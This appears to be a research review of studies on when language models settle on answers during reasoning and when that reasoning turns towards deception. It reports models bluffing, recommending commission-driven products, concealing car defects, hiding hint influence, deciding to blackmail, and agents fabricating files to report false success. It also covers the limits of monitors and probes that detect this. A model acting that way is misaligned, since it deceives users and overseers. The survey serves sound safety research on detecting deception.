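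Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model keeps deliberating in writing after a probe can read its answer from its internal state. Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, says in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the term is not meant to imply deception. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the phrase "New World Order" in a multiple-choice question. The probe was over 90% confident before the reasoning began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

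High confidence did not always last, however. On a question about Python code, the probe reached 90% confidence in one option while the trace used Python 2 rules. At step 38, the trace switched to Python 3 rules, and both the reasoning and the probe moved to another option. Treating 90% confidence as commitment would have misidentified both the answer the model committed to and when it did so.

In 215 of 522 traces on recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. These traces contained about half as many signs of changing course per step, such as backtracking or "wait", as the other traces (0.020 against 0.045). But individual signs did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence, so a reader cannot use the word "wait" to tell when the model's preferred answer changed.

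The type of probe can also change when the model's answer appears to settle. On DeepSeek-R1's recall questions, the attention probe averaged 88% accuracy across all positions, while a linear probe that read one token at a time averaged 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a research post, used single-token linear probes on Gemma-3-27B. Their accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of traces that averaged 260. The post concludes that the model computes its answer late, but the probes may have missed information spread across many tokens. Their target was also the correct answer, which was not always the one the model gave.

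### Cutting a trace at many points

Other studies forced answers along the whole trace to find where the answer settles. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, asked Qwen3.5-9B for an answer every 2,048 tokens. *Settle* (2026) looked for the point from which the forced answers stay correct on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) studied wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images, and scored the options at the start of the reasoning and after each quarter of it. The table compares their results with those of two studies introduced earlier.

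| Study | Model | What counts as settled | When the answer settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorup | Qwen3.5-9B | All later forced answers match the final one | Within the first 36% of the reasoning in half of traces |
| *Settle* | Two Qwen3 models and a Nemotron model | All later answers are correct | In 84% to 88% of traces, at a median of 19% to 32% of the way through |
| Scalena and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-20b | The largest jump in confidence has occurred | 13% to 23% of the way through for Gemma, 43% to 68% for gpt-oss |
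| *The Image Still Has a Say* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The wrong option stays ahead at all later checkpoints | By halfway in 34% of wrong answers |
| *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | Olmo-3-7B | All later answers are correct | By halfway in 0% to 19% of traces |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Scalena and colleagues, for example, left out questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and kept only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5. This selection removes many answers that were settled from the start and makes a clear jump more likely. In the traces that remained, confidence rose abruptly. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

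In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) forced five models to answer after each tenth of their reasoning traces. On average, the probability of the eventual answer rose along the trace, but as with the averaged neural recordings, a smooth average may hide sudden changes in individual traces. Reasoning also replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 7% to 11% of GPQA-Diamond questions and 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions.

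A forced answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the question. Near the end of its reasoning, Qwen3-8B often wrote a formatting command for boxing its answer, which pushed its forced answers towards option A and lowered its accuracy between the 90% and 100% cuts. A single forced answer also can't show whether the model was almost as likely to give a different one. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) therefore samples five short answers at each cut and records the fraction that match the final answer.

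### Dating a commitment without knowing the ending

All the dates in the table are retrospective, because they depend on how the trace ended. A monitor needs an online rule, which uses only what has happened so far.

Zhang and colleagues tried a simple stopping rule that stops when the log-odds reach 2 in either direction and the last three tokens favour the same answer. In the hotel reply, this rule would stop at token 3 and predict an honest answer. It did no better on the even-or-odd tasks, where it stopped almost as soon as the reply began and predicted the final answer only 51% to 52% of the time. It was right 95% of the time on the comparison task, where the preference flipped less often.

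Rules tuned on some replies and tested on others predicted 89% to 100% of final answers, on average 6 to 18 tokens before onset. But these rules applied only after the model had written a set fraction of the reply, between 35% and 75%. A monitor can calculate that fraction when a template fixes the reply's length, but not when the model writes freely.

Lorup found a similar gap on long traces. Stopping each trace at its retrospective date would have preserved every answer while using 35% to 44% of the usual tokens. An online rule that stopped after three matching forced answers in a row reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points. A token limit can also end a trace before its answer stops changing. On a set of 1,276 hard problems, 213 traces reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens, and letting them continue gave 32 more correct answers overall.

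Probes show that a model's final answer is often predictable before its trace ends. Goodfire reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the attention probe reached 95% confidence cut token use by 68% on recall questions and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the science questions, it cut token use by 33% with no loss of accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise when gpt-oss-20b had reached its final answer. The probe fired too early in 6% of traces on MATH-500 and in 3% to 20% on other datasets. Neither result shows that the model would resist a correction.

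### What makes the date early or late

Question difficulty explains part of the disagreement. A model that can recall an answer can settle on it before the reasoning starts, and the same question can be easy for one model and hard for another. In Boppana and colleagues' tests on recall questions, probe accuracy averaged over the whole trace rose from 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 73% for a 32-billion-parameter version and 88% for the full model.

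But difficulty cannot explain why Olmo-3-7B settled on its answers so late in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. The model was adding four- and six-digit numbers, and it could often give the correct sum without reasoning. When the researcher cut the reasoning traces short, accuracy dropped sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end. Even 80% of the way through, at most 44% of traces had reached a correct answer that lasted.

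The drop means that the model could answer at the start without having settled on that answer, since the reasoning that followed could still change what it would say. The drop does not show that the model lost the answer, because a cut in the middle of a column of digits may lead it to report the number it has just written.

When the answer settles also depends on whether the model uses its written steps to compute it. If it does, the answer can't settle before the model has written them. Ballon and colleagues tested this by replacing partial traces with other text of the same length. The full original traces raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points over no reasoning. Random tokens changed it by −4 to +4 points, traces from other questions changed it by −18 to +3, and the original tokens in random order raised it by 0 to 11. Most of the gain therefore came from reasoning about the same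 question, in its original order.

Written steps can also produce a wrong answer. In the addition study, ten traces ended in a wrong sum even though two versions of Olmo got the same problems right without reasoning. When the researcher gave each version these traces up to the final answer, one repeated the wrong sum all ten times and the other seven times. Some of this could be copying, since the traces may already have stated the wrong sum. But neither version was bound to make these errors when it read the question.

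It is also hard to tell which steps matter. Blocking the model's attention to a single step that used a carried digit had little more effect than blocking a random step. Blocking the preceding step as well disrupted the final version of the model more than blocking a random pair of steps. The model can apparently recover a missing number from nearby text, so a step that seems unnecessary when blocked alone may still be part of the computation.

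Finally, the definition can move the date a long way within a single trace. Suppose a model adds 345 and 567, which makes 912, and gives these forced answers along the way:

| Reasoning written | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 912 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 112 | 912 | 902 | 912 | 912 | 912 |

The answers 12 and 112 are partial sums, and 902 leaves out a carried digit. *Drop the Act* (2026) places commitment at the first correct forced answer, which here comes at 10%. A rule that requires the answer to stay correct places it at 80%. The online rule stops once three answers match, which happens here at 40%, and returns 12.

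For falsehoods, the result also depends on which answer the rule tracks. If the model gave 902 at every cut and at the end, then under the rule used in the addition study it would never have committed, because no forced answer was correct. Under Lorup's rule, it would have settled on 902 by the first cut.

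## At which sentence does reasoning turn towards a lie?

To estimate how likely a model's reasoning is to end in a lie, researchers let the model finish many times from the same point. Forcing an immediate answer does not measure this, because a model that would probably answer truthfully at sentence 10 may still lie at sentence 40. Merrill and Srivastava resampled in this way from about 1.46 million sentences of reasoning, in situations where deception is advantageous.

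### Resampling from a partial trace

The method has four steps:

1. Run the model several times on the same situation, and keep one trace that ends honestly and one that ends deceptively.
2. Fix a trace up to sentence *k* and generate 50 continuations from there, each running to the final action.
3. Count the deceptive ones. Their share is the counterfactual deception rate, *p*(*k*).
4. Repeat at other sentences and look for the largest jump.

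The change at sentence *k* is Δ(*k*) = *p*(*k*) − *p*(*k* − 1). The sentence is a deceptive commitment juncture if Δ(*k*) is above 0.3 and an honest one if Δ(*k*) is below −0.3.

Traces averaged between 43 and 70 sentences, depending on the model, so testing every sentence would have taken a lot of compute. Merrill and Srivastava first used a binary search to find the earliest sentence after which more than half of the continuations were deceptive. They then tested eight more sentences, each midway between the two neighbouring test points with the largest rise in the share of deceptive continuations. In total, they tested 14 or 15 sentences per trace. A binary search can miss the first crossing if that share rises above 50%, falls back and rises above it again.

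Suppose the hotel assistant reasons for six sentences before telling a guest that the lift works. The table gives invented deception rates for four traces that all end in this lie. The third trace comes from a prompt with a stronger incentive.

| Trace | Before reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden turn | 20% | 25% | 20% | 30% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Gradual drift | 20% | 35% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
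| Settled from the start | 90% | 90% | 95% | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Open to the end | 20% | 30% | 25% | 35% | 40% | 45% | 50% |

Only the first trace has a juncture, at sentence 4.

### Five situations in which deception pays

| Environment | The model's role | The action counts as deceptive if |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | A card player who lays cards face down and claims a rank | any card does not match the claimed rank |
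| Maze guide | A guide who sees the whole maze and earns money per instruction | the recommended direction is not on a shortest path |
| Investment adviser | An adviser paid by commission | the adviser recommends the product with the highest commission, lowest expected return and highest volatility |
| Car sales | A seller with a private list of defects | the seller conceals the defect the buyer is asking about |
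| Offer negotiation | A candidate answering a job offer | the candidate falsely claims to hold a better offer |

Software can check each label against the state of the game, so nobody had to judge the 94 million continuations by eye.

No prompt tells the model to deceive, but some come close. The maze guide's stated goal is to earn more by keeping the explorer in the maze longer. The car seller is given two options, disclosing the issue or concealing it, and the job candidate's options include claiming a higher offer. Bluffing is part of the card game. These lies arise from incentives, but the model does not have to come up with them on its own.

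### How large a jump has to be

If the true deception rate is *p*, an estimate from *n* continuations has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is largest when *p* is one half, where 50 continuations give √(0.25/50), or about 0.071. A jump is the difference between two such estimates. Their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.071² + 0.071²), or about 0.10, and a jump of 0.3 is about three standard errors. When both rates are near 10%, the standard error of the difference is 0.06, and the same jump is five standard errors.

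Searching each trace for its largest jump raises the odds of finding one by chance. If the true rate stays at 50%, two neighbouring estimates will show a rise above 0.3 about once in 1,000 comparisons. With a dozen or so comparisons per trace, about 1% of such traces would show a false juncture. That error is negligible when 16% of traces show a juncture, but it matters when only 2% do. Picking the largest rise also tends to overstate its size.

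To check whether 50 continuations per sentence were enough, Merrill and Srivastava drew 100 at every sentence of 100 traces. Where all 100 continuations showed a large jump, a subset of 50 placed it within one sentence of the same point in 94% of cases. Some of this agreement is expected because the 50 came from the same 100. The rates also depend on the sampling temperature, which the paper gives as 0.7 in the main text and 0.5 in an appendix.

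### Where the junctures fall

| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture | Mean position of the first one | Honest traces with an honest juncture | Mean position of the first one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

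When a deceptive trace has a juncture, the first one comes on average 57% to 67% of the way through. The share of traces with a juncture varies even more between environments than between models. For R1-Distill Llama-8B, it is 78.3% in car sales and 4.1% in offer negotiation.

Part of this variation may come from how often a model deceives. The deception rate must rise from its starting value to 100% over a deceptive trace and fall to zero over an honest one. If a model deceives in 90% of runs from some prompt, the rate has only 10 points to rise in a deceptive trace, unless it first dips, but 90 to fall in an honest one. The figures for gpt-oss-20b would fit a model that starts out likely to deceive, and do not necessarily mean that it turns honest more abruptly than others. R1-Distill Qwen-7B has the opposite pattern in the maze, with deceptive junctures in 81.8% of deceptive traces and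 honest junctures in 1.6% of honest traces.

The method's first step also excludes situations in which every run ended the same way. The table therefore leaves out lies that the prompt made certain, so its percentages are not estimates of how often lies in general have a juncture.

### Traces without a juncture

Between 42% and 84% of deceptive traces have no juncture. Some may drift gradually, and others may have been nearly settled before the reasoning began. In still others, the outcome may be open when the reasoning ends, so chance decides it as the model writes its action. The search may also have missed a jump between the sentences it tested.

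The published figures do not separate these cases. Among changes larger than 0.1, about two thirds were between 0.1 and 0.2, which is what gradual drift would produce. But changes of that size are only one or two standard errors, so many could be noise.

Gradual drift does occur in a related setting. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave R1-Distill Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, each with a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the first sentence of the trace into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, generating 100 continuations each time. The share that chose the hinted answer usually rose little by little. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, including whether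 to reconsider. The word "Wait" was 30% less common with a hint. These answers are wrong and conceal an influence, but they are not clearly lies.

The same researchers resampled traces in which four models decided to blackmail someone. An idea they removed from one sentence often returned in a later one, so they kept resampling until it stayed out of the rest of the trace. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan influenced the decision most. Statements about self-preservation had almost no influence and were the easiest to remove.

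### Can a reader or a classifier recognise the turn?

The junctures that Merrill and Srivastava give as examples also tend to set out a plan. In one, the model weighs the investor's interests against the commission and then concludes that the adviser should recommend Option 2.

They tested whether people could recognize the juncture by showing online workers extracts from traces that all ended deceptively. When the extract stopped just before the juncture, the majority of workers predicted deception in 26.1% of cases and called the rest unclear. When the extract included the juncture, the majority predicted deception in 78.7% of cases. The paper doesn't describe a control that added an ordinary sentence instead, so part of the increase may come from seeing more text.

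In a second task, workers marked the earliest sentence at which the decision became clear. They answered "no clear decision yet" 34.2% of the time. When a majority chose a sentence, it was the detected juncture in 96.8% of cases. Individual workers agreed with the method less often, from 63% of the time for gpt-oss-20b to 88% for R1-Distill Llama-8B.

Merrill and Srivastava also trained classifiers to recognise deceptive junctures in four environments and tested them on the fifth. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models.

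| Input to the classifier | AUROC in a new environment |
|---|---|
| Words of the latest sentence | 0.48–0.54 |
| Words of all the reasoning so far | 0.47–0.53 |
| Top-layer hidden state at the end of the sentence | 0.65–0.71 |
| Attention features | 0.64–0.73 |
| Attention features and a compressed hidden state | 0.70–0.76 |

Word cues failed because the vocabulary changes with the situation, from "commission" and "risk" in the investment task to "conceal" and "revealing" in car sales. The attention features measure how strongly the last token of a sentence attends to that sentence compared with earlier text, how spread out the attention is, and how both measures differ from those of previous sentences. The most useful features captured a sharp shift in what the model attended to. Some of the attention heads involved also affect how likely the model is to write the deceptive sentence.

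The classifier needs the juncture sentence as input, so it can recognise a turn only just after the model has written it. On average, at least a third of the reasoning is still to come at that point, which leaves room to intervene. But most sentences are not junctures, and at an AUROC of about 0.7 a monitor would either raise many false alarms or miss many junctures.

### Is a bad move a lie?

The maze label is the hardest to defend. It counts every direction off the shortest path as deceptive, which Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge mixes poor moves with deceptive ones. Recommending "left" is also not strictly a false statement, though an explorer would take it to mean that left is the quickest way out. The overall results do not depend on this label. Without the maze, the share of deceptive traces with a juncture falls from 58% to 52% for R1-Distill Qwen-7B and from 26% to 20% for R1-Distill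 Qwen-14B, and it changes by less than three points for the other two models.

One response is to define deception without referring to intent. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, count an output as deceptive if it contradicts information the model has and would help the model reach its goal if a trusting recipient acted on it. This definition would also cover a guide who is paid per instruction and carelessly gives a wrong turn, since the traveller would then need more instructions.

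Their experiment suggests that a better test is to change the incentive and see whether the behaviour changes. They had 18 models play two-player games in which the model chose an action and sent the other player a message about it. In one version, misreporting the action could win points. In others it could not, because every payoff was zero or the other player had already moved. All the models misreported in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more when it could win points. In the maze, researchers could pay the guide a flat fee instead, and any wrong turns that persisted would probably be errors.

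The guide's prompt lists the shortest directions, so missing information is unlikely to explain a wrong turn. But a model can act against correct information even when it has nothing to gain. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with nobody to deceive. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to move that way.

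To measure such mismatches, Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, and inferred from its past moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is

*R* = (highest expected value of any move) − (expected value of the move it made),

with both averages taken over the estimated belief. If the best move is worth 2.0 and the model makes one worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probes read the model's position less precisely afterwards. The measure is rough, since the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's moves from new positions after reasoning, where guessing would give 25%.

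They also tracked the model's beliefs and preferences as it reasoned, by asking it six questions about its surroundings and forcing it to choose a move. The preferred move changed 682 times in the decisions they examined this way. At least one of the six answers switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of these cases (2.1%). When the preference went from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct in 66 of 161 cases. The questions required a separate run of the model, so the answers show what it could report and not necessarily what it used to choose.

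The preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text also announced the choice, the preference had nearly always settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. So a sentence that announces a decision may come long after forced answers have stopped changing. Forced answers and resampling can still give different results for the text between those two points, because a preference that held in one trace might have changed in another continuation. Even when one move had over 90% of the probability, the preference later changed in 8.9% of cases.

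Inserting text into the reasoning could also change the choice. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the second-choice move was correct, the forced move switched every time if the eventual move had less than 70% of the probability, and 62.5% of the time if it had at least 95%.

### Do deceptive answers come undone more easily?

Merrill and Srivastava kept equal numbers of honest and deceptive traces, so their data cannot show which way reasoning tends to move a model. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, tested this with dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the employee a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model chose between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning. It was recommending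 what to do, so when it chose the deceptive option it was advising deception, not lying itself.

Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning tended to make models from the Gemma, Qwen, Olmo and Gemini families more likely to be honest, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Sometimes the instruction to reason alone changed the forced answer, before the model had written any reasoning. Taylor and Bergen found that models with better scores on reasoning tests misrepresented their actions more. These results are compatible because Taylor and Bergen compared different models, while Yuan and colleagues compared the same model with and without reasoning.

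The turn towards deception was often invisible in the text. Yuan and colleagues cut off Gemma 3 27B's reasoning traces just before the decision appeared and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict it. Gemini identified about 97% of the traces that led to honest recommendations but only 53% of those that led to deceptive ones, where guessing would give 50%.

The researchers then disturbed the process by paraphrasing the dilemma, generating new reasoning, or adding noise to the hidden states at every step. With each method, deceptive answers flipped to honest ones more often than the reverse. Yuan and colleagues conclude that deception is metastable, meaning that it holds until a small disturbance dislodges it. Their explanation is that deceptive answers occupy smaller or narrower regions of the space of hidden states, so a model moving through this space as it reasons tends to end up in the larger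 honest region.

For resampling, however, arithmetic is enough to explain the asymmetry, without any geometry. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 dilemmas twice, and 80% of its answers are honest. If 100 pairs go from honest to deceptive, about 100 must go from deceptive to honest, because both answers come from the same distribution and their order is arbitrary. The flip rate is then 100 out of 800, or 12.5%, for honest answers and 100 out of 200, or 50%, for deceptive ones. The rarer answer will flip at a higher rate, whichever it is. The same reasoning applies to paraphrases if the original wording is no different in kind from the others, and to noise if adding it has the same effect as sampling a new answer. When the models answered without reasoning, noise had no significant effect except in one model on one dataset.

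In the first of two more direct tests of the geometry, Yuan and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence, using equal numbers of traces that changed from honest to deceptive and from deceptive to honest. In Gemma 3 4B, runs of deceptive answers were shorter than runs of honest ones. Because the final outcomes were balanced, this is better evidence that deceptive answers are less stable.

The second test moved in small steps between the hidden states at the end of two traces that led to the same answer. If the answer's probability fell below 50% along the way, this counted as a sign of a hole in the region. The table shows how many paths stayed above 50%.

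| Model | Honest pairs | Deceptive pairs | Honest pairs with noise | Deceptive pairs with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |

Two models fit the geometric account, and the other two show little or no difference at this level of noise. Even the gaps in Olmo and Gemma 12B may not be holes. Apart from a rescaling, a model's token scores are a linear function of its final hidden state. If a token has more than half of the probability at both ends of a straight path between two of these states, it must have more than half everywhere along the path. If the researchers used these states, some of the deceptive answers must have started below 50%, and the gaps would indicate weaker confidence rather than holes in the region.

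*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* reports that when a model regenerates an answer from a partial reasoning trace, it reproduces correct answers more often than wrong ones, so greater stability is not unique to honesty either.

### Longer reasoning under an instruction to lie

People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth. Psychologists attribute the delay to the extra work of retrieving the truth, suppressing it and choosing something else to say. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in the number of tokens models write before answering. They gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone who answers without regard for the truth.

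| Model | Truth-teller's reasoning compared with the liar's | Compared with the indifferent speaker's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10% shorter | 9% shorter |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51% shorter | 52% shorter |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68% shorter | 75% shorter |

The Gemma figures cover only responses that included reasoning. Gemma skipped reasoning in 28% of its responses as a truth-teller and 6% as a liar. Some of the liars' traces resembled the human account, in that the model identified the correct option, ruled it out and then chose among the others.

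The parallel with reaction time has limits. An indifferent speaker doesn't need to suppress the truth, yet its reasoning was about as long as the liar's, or longer. But gpt-oss-120b still gave the correct answer 76% of the time in that role, so it may often have worked out the truth first. Each question also had one correct option and three wrong ones, which gave the liar more to choose from. And the models sometimes spent tokens working out what their role required. In a sequential-sampling model, that would count as non-decision time, so a longer trace doesn't necessarily mean a slower decision.

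The differences are averages over many questions, and Morales and colleagues did not test whether the length of a single trace can identify a lie. The length is also known only when the reasoning ends, so it cannot show at which sentence the model turned towards the lie.

These were instructed lies, but Morales and colleagues point to an analysis by Taylor and Bergen in which four models also reasoned for longer when they misrepresented their actions without being told to. This is compatible with the finding that reasoning favours honesty, because Yuan and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and measured the effect on the answers, whereas these studies compared the length of reasoning behind truthful and untruthful answers. A hard choice could both lengthen the reasoning and make deception more likely, even if further reasoning about the same choice would favour honesty.

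## Can a lie be detected before the answer begins?

Hidden states are available from the first token, unlike the length of a reasoning trace. Researchers have trained detectors on hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, and at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. They have also trained detectors for agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as opening files or calling tools. These detectors can read the hidden states several actions before the agent reports its result.

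Most results from the first two moments are about which answer a model will choose, whether or not the answer is true, while the agent results are about false reports.

### Before any reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four kinds of yes-or-no question. One kind asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima with an iPhone. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers built a probe to read the model's hidden state at the colon. Using 500 questions per task, they subtracted the average hidden state before "no" answers from the average before "yes" answers. They tested how well the resulting probe predicted the model's final answer on 500 other questions.

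They also checked how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning, first with three dots and then with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. The ranges in the table cover the five models.

| Question | AUROC of the probe | Answers that changed with dots | Answers that changed with faulty reasoning |
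|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does the statement follow from the description? | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

A probe could score well here by detecting the correct answer, which the models usually gave, but this can't explain the best results. Gemma 2 2B answered 77% of the anachronism questions correctly. If half of the sentences contained an anachronism, a probe that detected only the correct answer would have an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on how the errors were distributed. The actual figure was 0.997. Unless many of the errors were answers the software couldn't read, the probe must also have predicted most of the model's mistakes. These were honest mistakes, since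 the model had no reason to give a wrong answer.

These answers were predictable, but many were easy to reverse. The anachronism task had some of the highest AUROCs, yet faulty reasoning changed more answers on it than on any other task. A probe can therefore predict a model's answer almost every time even when faulty reasoning could still change it.

Cox and colleagues attribute the weaker results on logical deduction to the models working out those answers while reasoning. On average, reasoning did raise accuracy most on this task, which fits their explanation, but the differences between models do not. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (from 65% to 90% correct) and had the best logic probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst. The smaller model's answers may have been closer to guesses, which would be hard to predict from any hidden state because the researchers sampled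 them at a temperature of 0.7.

The probes seem to detect a judgement about the question. The order of options A and B was random, so a probe could not succeed by detecting a preferred letter. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the probe directions, the top-ranked words included "impossible" and "unacceptable". For gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason at length, the probes' AUROC stayed above 0.9 on anachronisms but was considerably lower on the other tasks.

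Reasoning models can still lean predictably towards one decision before they start reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool. In one example, a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume. Just before the first reasoning token, the AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on two sets of requests, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. It dropped at about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The first probe's prediction matched the last probe's more than 80% of the time.

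The researchers trained a separate probe at each position, so the drop does not come from using a direction at a position where it fits badly. The drop also does not show that the model's choice was lost, because each probe reads only one token, and later tokens can draw on the prompt through attention.

This study does not concern falsehood, because calling a tool is a choice, not a statement. The choice also depends heavily on the prompt, since a model should not call a tool when none fits the request. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether any tool fits the request.

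### When a hint changes the answer

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied something closer to dishonesty in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model appeared to have given already, or a tag in the prompt that marked an option as correct. If the model switched to the hinted option, they called its reasoning motivated. They kept only reasoning that did not mention the hint, so a reader would think the model had reached the answer without it.

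A nonlinear probe at the end of the prompt predicted which replies would be motivated. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, the dataset and the type of hint, and it did better here than a linear probe.

The researchers hinted at every option in turn, including the correct one, so switching to the hinted option could make the model's answer correct. The label therefore marks a concealed influence, whether or not the answer is false. The probe may also be detecting that the hint differs from the answer the model would have given without it, rather than a plan to rationalise. The model can switch only when the two differ, so a probe that detected this difference could rule out every case in which they match, without detecting whether the model will switch.

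### After the reasoning, before the answer

Mirtaheri and Belkin then placed probes at the end of the reasoning. Using only replies that gave the hinted answer, they tested whether the probes could identify which ones would have been different without the hint. For comparison, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, made the same judgement from the prompt, reasoning and answer. Probes at the end of the prompt did about as well as GPT-5-nano, although the model being probed had not yet produced any reasoning. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better, by a wide margin for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B and a small one for Llama-3.1-8B.

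A stronger reader might have narrowed the gap, but the result fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that Gemini could barely tell from the text when reasoning was heading towards a deceptive recommendation. Before the answer begins, a probe is most useful when the reasoning leaves something out. If the hotel assistant's reasoning ends with a plan to tell the guest that the lift works, a monitor can read that plan without a probe.

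The timing of a check also matters. In one test with Qwen3-8B, researchers trained classifiers to identify which of four options an expert had recommended. At layer 20, the classifiers were 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the 25% expected from guessing by the middle, and were 95% accurate at the end. Someone who checked only halfway through could conclude that the expert's recommendation no longer mattered.

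High classifier accuracy at the end does not show that the hint determined the answer, because classifiers could also recover the hint when the model did not follow it.

### Several actions before an agent reports

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* concerns false reports that an agent makes without being prompted to deceive. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete as requested, for example because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. The agent could admit the problem or hide it by guessing or making up a file. The researchers used 1,500 runs for training and 500 for testing, and half the runs in each set were deceptive.

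For each run, they identified the decisive step, the first one that reveals whether the outcome will be honest or deceptive. The detector reads only earlier steps. It averages the hidden states over the tokens in each step and then over the steps, separately for every layer. To score a new run *G*, it compares this average with those of the training runs:

score(*G*) = 2 × (average similarity to deceptive runs − average similarity to honest runs) + constant.

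This simplifies the paper's formula, which subtracts one statistical distance from another. Training adjusts the similarity measure so that the two groups of runs are far apart.

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* reports two sets of results. For the first, the researchers repeatedly removed steps from the end of the period before the decisive step, training a new detector each time. For the second, they applied the resulting eight detectors, without retraining, to stretches counted from the start of the run.

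| Steps the detector could read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All steps before the decisive one | 0.894 |
| All but the last | 0.857 |
| All but the last 4 | 0.849 |
| All but the last 7 | 0.904 |
| The first step only | 0.512 (mean of eight detectors) |
| The first 10 steps | 0.800 (mean of eight detectors) |

An outcome can be readable seven steps before the decisive one but not at the first step, because those two points can be far apart. If a run has 18 steps before the decisive one, removing the last seven leaves the first 11. By then the agent may have encountered the broken tool and tried other approaches. At step 1, it may not have encountered the problem yet.

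The test that produced the 0.904 figure includes only runs with more than seven steps before the decisive one, because shorter runs have nothing left once those seven steps are removed. The longer runs may be easier to classify, so the figure does not show that the signal is stronger seven steps earlier. All eight detectors, including those trained on other stretches, had their highest AUROC on this test. The figure for the first ten steps likewise covers only runs that were long enough.

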